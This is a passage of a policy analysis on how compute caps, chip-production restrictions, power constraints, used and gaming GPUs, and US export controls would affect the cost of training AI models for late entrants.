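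A training site could save money by installing less backup power equipment. Cloud data centers need backup power so that customers don't lose service, whereas a training run that loses power can restart from its last checkpoint. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* notes that AI data centers may need less backup, depending on how reliable they have to be. The savings could matter because electrical work makes up about half of construction costs.

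The first data centers in a country tend to be expensive. Lagos entered the index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market, mainly because builders had to set up supply chains and find expertise from scratch. A year later it ranked 27th, at $10.50 per watt. A late entrant without a data-center industry might pay this premium only once.

Data-center construction is also getting more expensive while chips get cheaper. US construction costs rose 13% in 2026, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*, and Turner & Townsend's head of data centers in North America expects them to rise another 6% to 10% over the next year. If the power needed for a fixed training run falls by 25% a year, as the supercomputer trend implies, and construction costs per watt rise by 6% to 10%, the cost of building data-center capacity for that run falls by only about 20% a year.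 The cost of the chips falls by 33% a year if their price-performance grows by 49%.

### Building times and waits for power

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes 2.1 years to build. Build times for the sites it had tracked when it first published its figures ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A gigawatt is more than twenty times the average power that a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Smaller sites can be built much faster. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

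Late entrants will probably take longer than these records suggest. Epoch AI measures from the first land clearing shown in satellite images or permits, which excludes earlier time spent finding a site and negotiating for power. The sites are also American, and the companies behind them, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are experienced and very rich.

Connecting a data center to the grid often takes as long as building it. In Turner & Townsend's 2026 survey of 400 industry professionals, more than half said that a connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said more than two. Access to electricity was a significant obstacle for 56%. The wait is far longer in the most crowded rich cities. Archdesk, a construction-software company, relays an estimate by the property firm JLL that a new 50 MW site would wait about 8 years in London and 10 in Amsterdam. A 90-day training run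 of 10^26 FLOP requires about 50 MW.

Small loads avoid most of this. In the industrial areas that the Brazil and Mexico study examined, a load of about 1 MW usually needs no upgrades, while a site above 10 MW typically needs its own substation. Above 1 MW, the local utility may have to reinforce its transformers, which adds a wait for equipment to the wait for permits.

Developers can also work around the grid, usually by installing gas turbines on site, but these pollute the air nearby. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis after xAI installed its turbines there. Developers can also accept interruptions to their power supply. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, during the hours of highest demand. He adds that operators would already do this if it were easy. Training runs could tolerate such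 pauses better than a chatbot service, since nobody is waiting for an answer.

A compute cap would probably shorten these queues only a little. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of US AI servers' power in 2024 and will use roughly 20% in 2030. The rest goes to running models, which most proposed caps would not limit.

### Existing university and supercomputer sites

Many late entrants wouldn't have to build new data centers. Apertus was trained on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that already had a grid connection, engineers and a cooling system that uses water from Lake Lugano. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, which draw about 7 MW at the power limit set for the training. Apertus used 38% of them. Coles and colleagues report that the center that runs Alps could move servers between groups of users by changing labels in its management software, and did so to give the Apertus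 team more chips before a release deadline.

Sharing the machine caused trouble for others, though. Preparing the training text took only about 60 server-hours in the final setup, but it loaded the shared storage so heavily that other scientists could use it less for a while. When the team crawled websites from the center's network, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If they had blocked the center's addresses, researchers in unrelated fields would have lost access to outside services. The team also had to move its 63 terabytes of training text to faster storage to keep the speed steady.

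Computing capacity is the other limit. At the pace of the Apertus run, all 10,752 chips would take about 50 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and 17 months to perform 10^26. Few governments would take a national supercomputer away from climate and physics research for that long. A center could replace its chips with newer ones and do more computation on the same grid connection, but the newest racks need liquid cooling, which older data halls may lack.

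### Who would find power an obstacle

Power is at most a minor obstacle to a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run needs 40 servers and under 1 MW, and a university that can't spare that much power can spread the run over a year and use a quarter as much.

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would still only slightly hinder a country with a supercomputer like Alps, or a developer willing to train for a year on about 1 MW. A state or firm that wants the model in 90 days and has no suitable site would probably wait one to two years for a grid connection.

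The obstacles become serious at 10^26. A wealthy company that can buy gas turbines might lose only months, while a public body that depends on the grid near London or Amsterdam could wait most of a decade. A 45 MW load is a barrier for a university or a small state with a weak grid. Spreading the run over a year cuts the load to 11 MW, which is more manageable but still requires a new substation in many places.

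Only a few large states and companies could obtain the 450 MW needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, and spreading the same run over a year would still take 110 MW. The load for a fixed run falls as chips become more efficient. If operations per watt keep growing by 34% a year, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP will need about 45 MW in eight years, as much as one of 10^26 FLOP needs now.

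## What a halt in chip-factory expansion would do to prices

Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million in the reference case. If hardware keeps improving by 49% a year, the same run will cost about $350,000 in ten years. Some advocates of a compute cap also want powers to restrict chip production. Restrictions would slow the fall in cost, and a complete halt in making AI chips would probably stop it. But companies already own enough chips for thousands of runs at this ceiling every year, so a late entrant could still do one if the owners were willing to sell or rent.

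### Three ways to restrict chip production

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways for governments to intervene in chip manufacturing, from watching for new factories to shutting existing ones. Three of them would affect prices differently:

- **Halt in expansion:** companies build no new factories for AI chips, but existing ones keep running.
- **Production ban:** nobody makes new AI chips, though factories can still make chips for phones and other devices.
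- **Equipment ban:** the companies that make chip-manufacturing machines stop selling them.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would let most AI chip production continue. Inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory to the data center, and production would stop only where they couldn't. The council in charge, initially the United States and China, could also limit yearly output to the replacement of ageing chips plus "modest expansion". If tracking failed, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a production halt as the worst case. They think it is feasible because so few companies make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but unlikely to be necessary because there are few enough sites for inspectors to monitor.

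Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole council. This is because a state that left the agreement could keep making chips in its factories for many years, whereas the chips it had already bought would be useful for only a few. Members would not normally sell chips or machines to states outside the agreement.

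The campaign group PauseAI argues for acting on the supply chain in its web page *Building the Pause Button*, which shares its title with the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. PauseAI names TSMC, its machine supplier ASML, and the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. A new factory also costs $10 to $20 billion. PauseAI mainly wants to use these bottlenecks to control who can use AI chips, but they would also let a few governments stop production. A partial equipment ban already exists, since the Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

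### How each measure would affect prices

Performance per dollar would keep improving after a halt in expansion. Nvidia made the GB300 faster than the GB200 on the same manufacturing process, and owners could refit existing factories with newer machines unless an equipment ban stopped them. Without refits, further gains would have to come from better designs. Growth in transistor counts accounts for improvement of about 27% a year, and dividing the 49% yearly trend by it (1.49 / 1.27) leaves about 17% a year for everything else. That is an optimistic estimate of what design alone could add, because some of the 17% came from shorter number formats and from putting more silicon in each package. The 6% a year that buyers gained while still using the H100 is a more cautious estimate.

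A production ban would immediately stop new generations of chips. Late entrants would have to buy used chips or rent them, and the price would depend on what the owners could earn from them.

An equipment ban would work more slowly than a production ban because machines already in factories would keep running. Output would eventually fall if the ban also covered spare parts and repairs. SK hynix came within months of losing its memory-bonding machines when the supplier withdrew its engineers. The ban would therefore affect prices like a halt in expansion at first and more like a production ban later.

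The MIRI draft also restricts research into better AI chips and into ways of manufacturing them, which could affect prices more than its production rules. Factories could then run at full capacity for years without making a FLOP much cheaper, unless competitors caught up with Nvidia's frozen designs and profit margins fell.

The cap on training compute would reduce demand for chips, but perhaps not for long. If training takes 20% to 35% of AI servers' power, as Smith and colleagues assumed, a cap that freed all of it would let owners run 25% to 54% more copies of finished models. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If demand for running models grew at that rate, it would absorb the freed chips within five months, and a production ban would then push chip rents up. Prices can rise a long way when factories can't add capacity quickly, as in 2026, when ordinary DRAM became more than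 six times as expensive.

### How long AI chips last

Under a production ban, the supply of chips would shrink as they wore out, but estimates of how long they last differ. SpaceDaily reports that the investor Michael Burry and other critics expect AI chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. According to Fortune (2025), Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate the loss in value of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, but the research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated.

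Much of this dispute is about when a chip stops being worth running. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology-policy center at Princeton, explains that a data center with limited power earns more by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that for Nvidia's V100 and later designs, developers stopped using a chip for the largest models a median of 3.9 years after its release. In both cases, old chips are dropped because newer ones are available, so if new generations stopped, owners would have good reason to run their chips until they broke.

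Chips may last much longer than three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the three-year claim to an anonymous Google engineer quoted by an anonymous investor. He points to Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of its best-cooled GPUs, over 95% still worked after three years, and between 60% and more than 90% still worked after six, depending on their position. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud chief said the company had never retired an A100 server.

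SpaceDaily cites a failure rate of 9% a year from Meta's Llama training. That figure probably includes many faults that didn't destroy a chip. Meta's run had about 17 unexpected interruptions a year per 100 GPUs from all causes, and a restart fixes many such faults.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, tracked errors for 855 days on a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. The machine's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, and operators could clear many errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. But in simulations, larger systems needed 5% to 20% more hardware to cover for GPUs that were temporarily out of action.

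Older chips may be a poor guide to the reliability of newer ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100. Scher and colleagues would also forbid unauthorized reuse of parts from broken chips, which would make repairs harder.

Most of this evidence points to losses of 2% to 9% of chips a year. At those rates, 39% to 82% of today's chips would still work after ten years, or fewer if failures became more common with age. At the end of 2025, buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s), including about 13 million bought that year. Replacing 2% to 9% of the stock would take 0.4 to 1.8 million a year, or 3% to 14% of 2025 sales. Unless the "modest expansion" were large, MIRI's yearly limit would therefore affect the industry almost as much as a production ban.

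Using chips for longer would also make training cheaper for those who already own them. A $40,000 GPU costs $1.14 an hour if its price is spread over four years, but 46 cents if it is spread over ten. Including housing and electricity, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost the chips' owner $6 million instead of $11 million. A renter would benefit only if no other customer would pay the owner more.

### The existing stock compared with the cap

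The stock of chips is very large compared with the proposed ceilings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The table applies the reference case's 40% utilization to Colossus 2 and to the upper estimate of 16 million for the total stock.

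| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time needed on 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Runs per year on the end-2025 stock | Runs per year after a ten-year production ban, with 9% of chips lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 28 minutes | 200,000 | 79,000 |
| 10^25 | 4.6 hours | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^26 | 1.9 days | 2,000 | 790 |
| 10^27 | 19 days | 200 | 79 |

The times measure only capacity, since nobody could spread a small model over 1.5 million chips and still use 40% of their speed. Even after ten years without new chips, the total supply wouldn't prevent a late entrant from training at a low ceiling. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take 3,200 H100s, or 0.02% of the end-2025 stock. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would take 2% of the stock, which would be much harder to obtain.

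A late entrant would depend on a few owners for access to chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. With no new chips on the way, these companies would have less reason to sell the ones they had. They could still rent them out, but a late entrant would have to outbid customers who wanted to run models.

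### Who could hold chips under MIRI's draft

The MIRI draft would also require owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that the government had declared to the international authority, where inspectors would monitor it. Chips count as a group if they share a site, work on the same task or are linked at over 25 gigabits per second. Three standard eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would be over the limit, as would a single GB200 rack. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them where necessary.

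Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Every transfer would need approval and two weeks' notice.

If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the limit of 16 H100s. These chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training begins, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ceiling. The set costs about $500,000, so the rule would also affect very few individuals.

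That last reason depends on prices staying high. With gains of 49% a year, the same computing power would cost about $9,000 after ten years, and the rule would apply to many hobbyists and small firms. If the chips stopped improving, the price would stay closer to $500,000 and the rule would remain manageable for longer.

A late entrant's training run at the compute ceiling would fall under these rules in any case, because a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 320 H100s, twenty times the limit. A state inside the agreement could legally do the run in a declared facility with inspectors' approval. A state outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy the chips.

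### Prices after ten years

The next table starts from the reference case and assumes that, without a shortage, rents fall as fast as performance per dollar improves. The two halt-in-expansion rows use annual rates of 17% and 6% for chips from existing factories. The doubled and tripled rents are illustrations, not forecasts. For comparison, H100 rents rose by about two thirds in the year to September 2026, while companies were still adding chips.

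| Scenario | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.9 million | $19 million | $1.9 billion |
| Trend continues at 49% a year | $35,000 | $350,000 | $35 million |
| Trend continues at 22% a year | $260,000 | $2.6 million | $260 million |
| Expansion stops, 17% a year, no shortage | $400,000 | $4.0 million | $400 million |
| Expansion stops, 6% a year, rents double | $2.1 million | $21 million | $2.1 billion |
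| Production stops, rents unchanged | $1.9 million | $19 million | $1.9 billion |
| Production stops, rents triple | $5.7 million | $57 million | $5.7 billion |

A halt in expansion might not raise prices much. If designs kept improving by 17% a year and hardware progress would otherwise have slowed to 22% a year, a capped training run would cost only about one and a half times as much as it would without the halt. Existing factories would also keep making chips. At 2025's output, the stock of H100-equivalents would grow five- to sevenfold in ten years, even after losses of 2% to 9% a year. Chip rents would probably double only if demand for running models grew faster than the stock.

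A production ban would have a much larger effect, but its value to the drafters depends on the compute ceiling. A run at 10^24 FLOP would cost a few million dollars even if rents tripled, which many universities and most states could afford. At 10^27 FLOP, a ban would keep the price in the billions instead of letting it fall to between $35 million and $260 million. A ban would therefore do the most to keep newcomers out at high ceilings, but MIRI, which names a ban as a fallback, proposes one of the lowest ceilings.

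### Objections to restricting production

A production ban would also limit harmless uses of AI. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a ban would lose the value new chips could have produced outside AI research, and for that reason favors letting production continue under monitoring. The loss could be large, because Epoch AI expected the stock of AI chips to roughly triple again in 2026. A ban at the end of 2025 would have left users with about a third of the capacity they would otherwise have had a year later. People could keep using existing models on existing chips, and phone chips would be largely unaffected because they lack the large high-bandwidth memory of AI chips.

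Critics of a US bill to halt data-center construction have raised similar objections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the bill would hand China the lead in AI (Reason, 2026). Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that companies would build elsewhere and the United States would lose the leverage it gets from hosting data centers. These arguments apply less to chip factories, which need ASML's machines wherever they are, but a halt by one country alone would still give business to competitors abroad.

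Higher prices would also reward anyone who made chips outside the agreement. According to PauseAI, the Chinese company SMIC could make some advanced chips without EUV machines by 2024, but with many defects. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that copying the whole supply chain would take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade, though it presents its ideas as a first draft. An equipment ban would help keep that time long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to leave.

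A ban on making new chips would also remove a reason for states to join an international AI agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which states that accept safety rules may buy large numbers of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues likewise count the right to make and own chips as an incentive for members. Under a ban, an agreement could offer members access only to existing chips.

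After a government lifted a long ban, the price of training might not begin to fall again for years, because new factories take years to open, as the 2026 memory shortage shows. Factories that had only stopped making AI chips could restart much sooner, particularly if they had kept their machines and engineers busy with other products. If governments scrapped both the chips and the supply chain, Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for advanced AI. They see this delay as an advantage, because other states would have time to respond if one left the agreement, but they doubt that it outweighs the drawbacks.

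## Used data-center GPUs and consumer graphics cards

A late entrant that can't afford new data-center chips could buy used ones or gaming cards. At the lowest prices sellers quote, used A100s cut the hardware cost of a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP to about $5 million, against $13 million for new H100s. But they use so much power per operation that over several years they cost more than Nvidia's newer GB200. Researchers have trained a small model on gaming cards for under $7,000, but that run used a sixtieth of 10^24 FLOP, and the method is harder to apply to larger models.

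### Resale prices in 2026

Quotes for a used A100 differ by a factor of five. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, 2026) put the price at $2,800 to $4,500 in April, while *GPU Resale vs Rental* (Barkr, 2026) gave $10,000 to $15,000 in the same month. For the 40 GB version, *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reported refurbished cards at about $7,800 and a Reddit comment that mentioned $2,000 to $4,000.

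Some of the spread comes from differences between the products. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory, and it may be sold as a loose card or inside a working server. Barkr finds that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, because the buyer of a single card still needs a machine to put it in. The sources of these figures also have a commercial interest in the market. Standard Mobile Company is a reseller, and Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral.

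Used H100s cost far more. Barkr puts the price at $25,000 to $30,000, close to that of a new one. During the mid-2024 shortage, they sold for as much as $50,000, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*.

Resale prices rose in 2026. Barkr's index, which adjusts for the mix of GPUs sold, went from 105.5 in December 2025 to a record 118.2 in March (July 2024 = 100). By September, a B200 sold for 158% of its launch price, according to Silicon Data figures reported in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026). The H100 had kept more than half of its launch price after four years, and the A100 had kept 25%. In China, where export controls limit supply, the price of A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that 32 GB versions of the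 V100, a 2017 GPU, had also begun to sell at a premium of about $200.

Rising rents help keep used GPU prices up, since owners won't sell a chip cheaply while it still earns money. Tom's Hardware reports in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029. CITP had doubted the demand for old chips, but it relied on the low rents of December 2025.

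### When an old chip loses to a new one

An old chip's price matters less than it seems, because the owner also pays for power and space. The table below spreads each chip's price over four years of constant use and assumes 40% utilization. For electricity and housing, it starts from the H100's 40 cents an hour and scales that by each chip's rated power. Speeds are 16-bit. The used chips look cheaper than they should next to the GB200, because only the GB200 price includes the server and network.

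| Chip | Price per GPU | Power and housing per hour | GPU-hours for 10^24 FLOP | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | free | $0.17 | 5.6 million | $0.95 million |
| A100, low quote | $4,500 | $0.23 | 2.2 million | $0.79 million |
| A100, high quote | $12,500 | $0.23 | 2.2 million | $1.3 million |
| H100, used | $27,500 | $0.40 | 0.69 million | $0.82 million |
| GB200 | $46,500 | $0.69 | 0.28 million | $0.56 million |

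Even a free V100 costs 1.7 times as much per operation as a GB200 bought at full price. For the A100, power and housing alone come to $0.51 million, so an A100 would have to sell for less than about $800 to match the GB200. The older chips do even worse in practice because neither has circuits for 8-bit training, and the V100 also lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers now train in.

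The GB200's lead depends on a buyer getting one at that price. If it cost 58% more, as the B200 did on the resale market, the run would cost $0.77 million, about the same as on A100s at $4,500. That is probably one reason old chips have kept their value.

Used chips make more sense for a buyer who is short of cash. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,030 used A100s, which cost $4.6 million at the low quote, before the cost of servers. The 129 GB200 GPUs that would do the same work cost $6 million. The A100s would draw about 0.8 MW, nearly twice as much as H100s doing the same run.

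A developer that wants only one model can also sell the chips after the run and pay only for their fall in value, which depends on when it buys and sells. The 320 H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $8.8 million used. If a developer had bought them in December 2025 and sold them in March 2026, and their price had followed Barkr's index, it would have gained about $1 million before fees, more than the cost of the run's power and housing. A developer that bought at the peak in 2024 would have lost about 45% by April 2026.

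### What a gaming card offers

Nvidia's top gaming cards do a lot of arithmetic for their launch price. The table compares them with the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with more memory. Prices are for the card alone.

| Card | Price | 16-bit speed per $1,000 (10^12 FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,599 at launch | 103 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 at launch | 105 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
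| RTX PRO 6000 | $8,565 at launch | 59 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 in August 2026 | 31 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| H100 | $26,000 in 2025 | 38 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |

At launch prices, an RTX 5090 offers almost three times as much speed per dollar as an H100, but few buyers could expect launch prices in 2026. The New Indian Express reports that the RTX PRO 6000 rose from $8,565 in March 2025 to $13,250 and then $16,000 as memory became scarce. That increase took its speed per dollar from well above the H100's to slightly below it. Some used gaming cards with plenty of memory also rose in price. Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026) found that the RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, sold at Czech auctions for the equivalent of $760 to $970 in summer 2025. Two sold in May and June 2026 for about $870 and $1,530. A comparable AMD card did not rise in price.

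Gaming cards also lack several things that training needs:

- **Memory in one place.** An RTX 5090 has more memory for each unit of speed than an H100, and more bandwidth too. But the memory comes in pieces of 32 GB, so a large model has to be spread over many cards.
- **Fast links.** H100s in a server exchange data over NVLink at up to 900 GB/s. The RTX 5090 has only the server's ordinary PCIe connection, with a limit of 128 GB/s.
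- **Error correction.** The H100 corrects single flipped bits in its memory. Gaming cards protect their memory less thoroughly, so an error is more likely to reach the model unnoticed.
- **Permission.** Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card drivers doesn't allow data-center use, with an exception for blockchain processing. When Nvidia introduced the clause in 2017, it said it didn't intend to stop research below data-center scale.

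The licence also keeps gaming cards out of the large rental market. *Puro-2B* gives it as the reason public clouds rarely offer the RTX 5090. A late entrant that wants hundreds of these cards would have to buy them, and would probably be running a data center as Nvidia meant the term.

### Puro-2B and its $5,090

A team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing trained Puro-2B, a model with two billion parameters, from scratch on RTX 5090s. The paper's title gives the cost of matching Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, as "within $5090". The text gives a cost of about $6,900, which is for a different version of Puro-2B.

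Both versions share a first stage, in which 24 cards trained on 439 billion tokens for ten days at a cost of $1,840. The team then moved to 96 cards. The cheaper version, which the paper's title refers to, trained on another 480 billion tokens, for a total of 14,262 GPU-hours and $4,370. It scored higher than Qwen2-1.5B on average over 15 tests. The best version trained on 960 billion tokens after the first stage, for a total of 22,514 GPU-hours and $6,890, and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Alibaba's next small model. Neither version's cost includes experiments, failed runs, data preparation or salaries.

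The low cost partly reflects the accounting. *Puro-2B* uses a cost of 31 cents per GPU-hour, which spreads the team's own hardware and electricity over five years. It compares this ownership cost with an H200's rental price of $4.00 an hour and finds that the RTX 5090 gives 2.7 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar. But a $40,000 H100, spread over five years in the same way, costs $1.06 an hour with electricity. At peak speed, a dollar then buys 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP on the H100 and 2.4 × 10^18 on the RTX 5090.

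The gaming card falls behind because the card is a small part of the cost. Over five years, 31 cents an hour adds up to about $13,000 per card. Electricity is perhaps $3,000 of that, which leaves about $10,000 for the card, its share of the server and the network.

The rest of the saving came from efficiency. The run took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so each card averaged 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 99% of its 16-bit peak. This was possible because most of the work ran in 8-bit arithmetic and the team fitted the model and software closely to the hardware. In the reference case, the same number of operations would cost $32,000 on rented H100s, but a team that tuned a small model this carefully on H100s would also pay much less.

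### Scaling up to 10^24 FLOP

At the Tsinghua team's cost per operation, 10^24 FLOP would take 1.3 million GPU-hours and cost about $410,000. This assumes that a run with 60 times as much computation would go as smoothly as theirs, and the result depends on what the developer trains.

Reaching the ceiling by training the same two-billion-parameter model for longer would take 83 trillion tokens, or about 42,000 per parameter. The usual rule of thumb is 20, and Puro-2B had already used 700. Such a run would waste most of the compute and would not produce a model near the best that the ceiling allows.

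At the other extreme, a model of 91 billion parameters, the size the rule of thumb suggests for 10^24 FLOP, needs 1.5 TB of memory. That fills at least 46 RTX 5090s, or six servers, before the cards store any intermediate results. The Tsinghua team split its model into two to four groups of layers and avoided splitting individual layers, because the cards would have had to exchange data within every layer over their slow links. With 46 or more groups, many cards would sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

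An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is the most promising compromise. It takes up 0.2 TB, so each server can hold a whole copy on its eight cards, and the servers need to exchange only updates to the parameters.

That exchange would still slow the run. At the Tsinghua team's batch size, about 700 cards would calculate for roughly three seconds per step. Each server would then send about 44 GB, which takes about a second over its 400-gigabit network connection at full speed. If the cards waited for each transfer, the run would cost nearly $0.5 million. The team already saw some of this slowdown when it went from 24 cards to 96 and each card's speed fell by 19%.

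Nvidia's driver makes the links between gaming cards slower than they need to be, because it blocks direct transfers and routes all data through the server's main memory. The Tsinghua team used a modified driver to raise the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB/s. A second change more than doubled the speed between servers. The team warns that Nvidia doesn't support such changes, and says the licence prevents it from describing the second one. The same recipe works with the standard driver, but more slowly.

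Errors and breakdowns would also matter more. Seven hundred cards running for 90 days would use almost 70 times as many GPU-hours as Puro-2B did, so a fault too rare to cause problems for the Tsinghua team could occur dozens of times.

### Training over slow links

In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that reduces how much the machines need to communicate. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. On models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo with eight groups matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data.

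The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, on three continents. The GPUs were busy 96% of the time when all the servers were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world.

That run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, four times as much as Puro-2B but only a seventeenth of 10^24. It also had NVLink inside every server. DiLoCo reduces traffic between groups of GPUs, but each group still needs enough memory for a full copy of the model and fast links between its GPUs. Gaming cards could therefore benefit from DiLoCo when the model fits in one server. For the 91-billion-parameter model, a group would need at least six servers, and the slow links between them would be inside the group, where DiLoCo doesn't help.

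### Ceilings within reach

The table lists the hardware needed for a 90-day training run at each ceiling. The last column compares the A100s with Standard Mobile Company's estimate that AI upgrades will put $4.2 billion of used GPUs on the market in 2025 and 2026.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | RTX 5090s | Used A100s | A100s at $4,500 each | Share of the used market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700 | 1,030 | $4.6 million | 0.1% |
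| 10^25 | 7,000 | 10,300 | $46 million | 1% |
| 10^26 | 70,000 | 103,000 | $460 million | 11% |
| 10^27 | 700,000 | 1.03 million | $4.6 billion | 110% |

Used data-center GPUs and gaming cards are both realistic options for a 10^24 FLOP training run. A university with 0.8 MW of available power could run 1,030 used A100s, and a skilled team could probably train an 11-billion-parameter model on 700 gaming cards. But the gaming cards would cost about $10,000 each including the server, or around $7 million in total, which is more than the price of GB200s that would do the same work. Gaming cards suit a group that already owns them or can't buy data-center chips.

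Gaming cards are no longer practical at 10^25 operations. An 11-billion-parameter model would need 150 trillion tokens to use that much compute, over seven times what the developers of Solar Open planned to use, and a much larger model would not fit in one server of gaming cards. Used A100s remain possible. Compute Exchange (2026), which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July, says buyers ask for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. But a run on 10,300 A100s needs about 1,290 servers. At the failure rate Lablup measured, six servers would fail each day, and a newcomer that lost 1.9 hours to each failure would lose about half of its training time. Newer chips would do the same work in far fewer servers.

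Neither used data-center GPUs nor consumer graphics cards work for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. A single buyer would need over 80 MW of power and at least a tenth of the used market, which would drive up prices.

Used hardware should become more useful as the H100 ages. The A100's price has fallen to 25% of what it was at launch. If the H100's price falls to 25% of the $30,000 it cost in 2023, the 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP will cost $2.4 million plus servers. H100s also cost little more than half as much per operation to power and house as A100s, and they can train in 8-bit arithmetic.

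## What export controls add to the cost for restricted states

All the prices so far assume that the seller can legally sell to the buyer. For a restricted state (one to which export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips), the best chip on legal sale may be slow and expensive. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay within US limits, and by Epoch AI's figures it cost about three times as much per operation as an H100. If hardware price-performance improves by 49% a year, a threefold premium puts a late entrant 2.8 years behind on price. The premium wouldn't keep a Chinese company from training at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but at 10^27 FLOP the company would probably run short of chips before money.

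### The first thresholds

The current controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second is exactly at this limit.
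- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more.

The bureau would refuse most licence applications. The limits on chips took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after new limits on chipmaking tools. The chip limits also covered chips made abroad with US technology or software, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia.

Epoch AI's price trend measures chip performance as arithmetic speed multiplied by bit width, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security now calls total processing performance (TPP). The controls applied only to chips that met conditions on both performance and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing only the links. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but links slowed to 400 GB/s.

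The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later, announcing in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that link speed would no longer count. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that limit, a company could split a fast design into several small chips that each stayed under 4,800 TPP. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the strictest controls now apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

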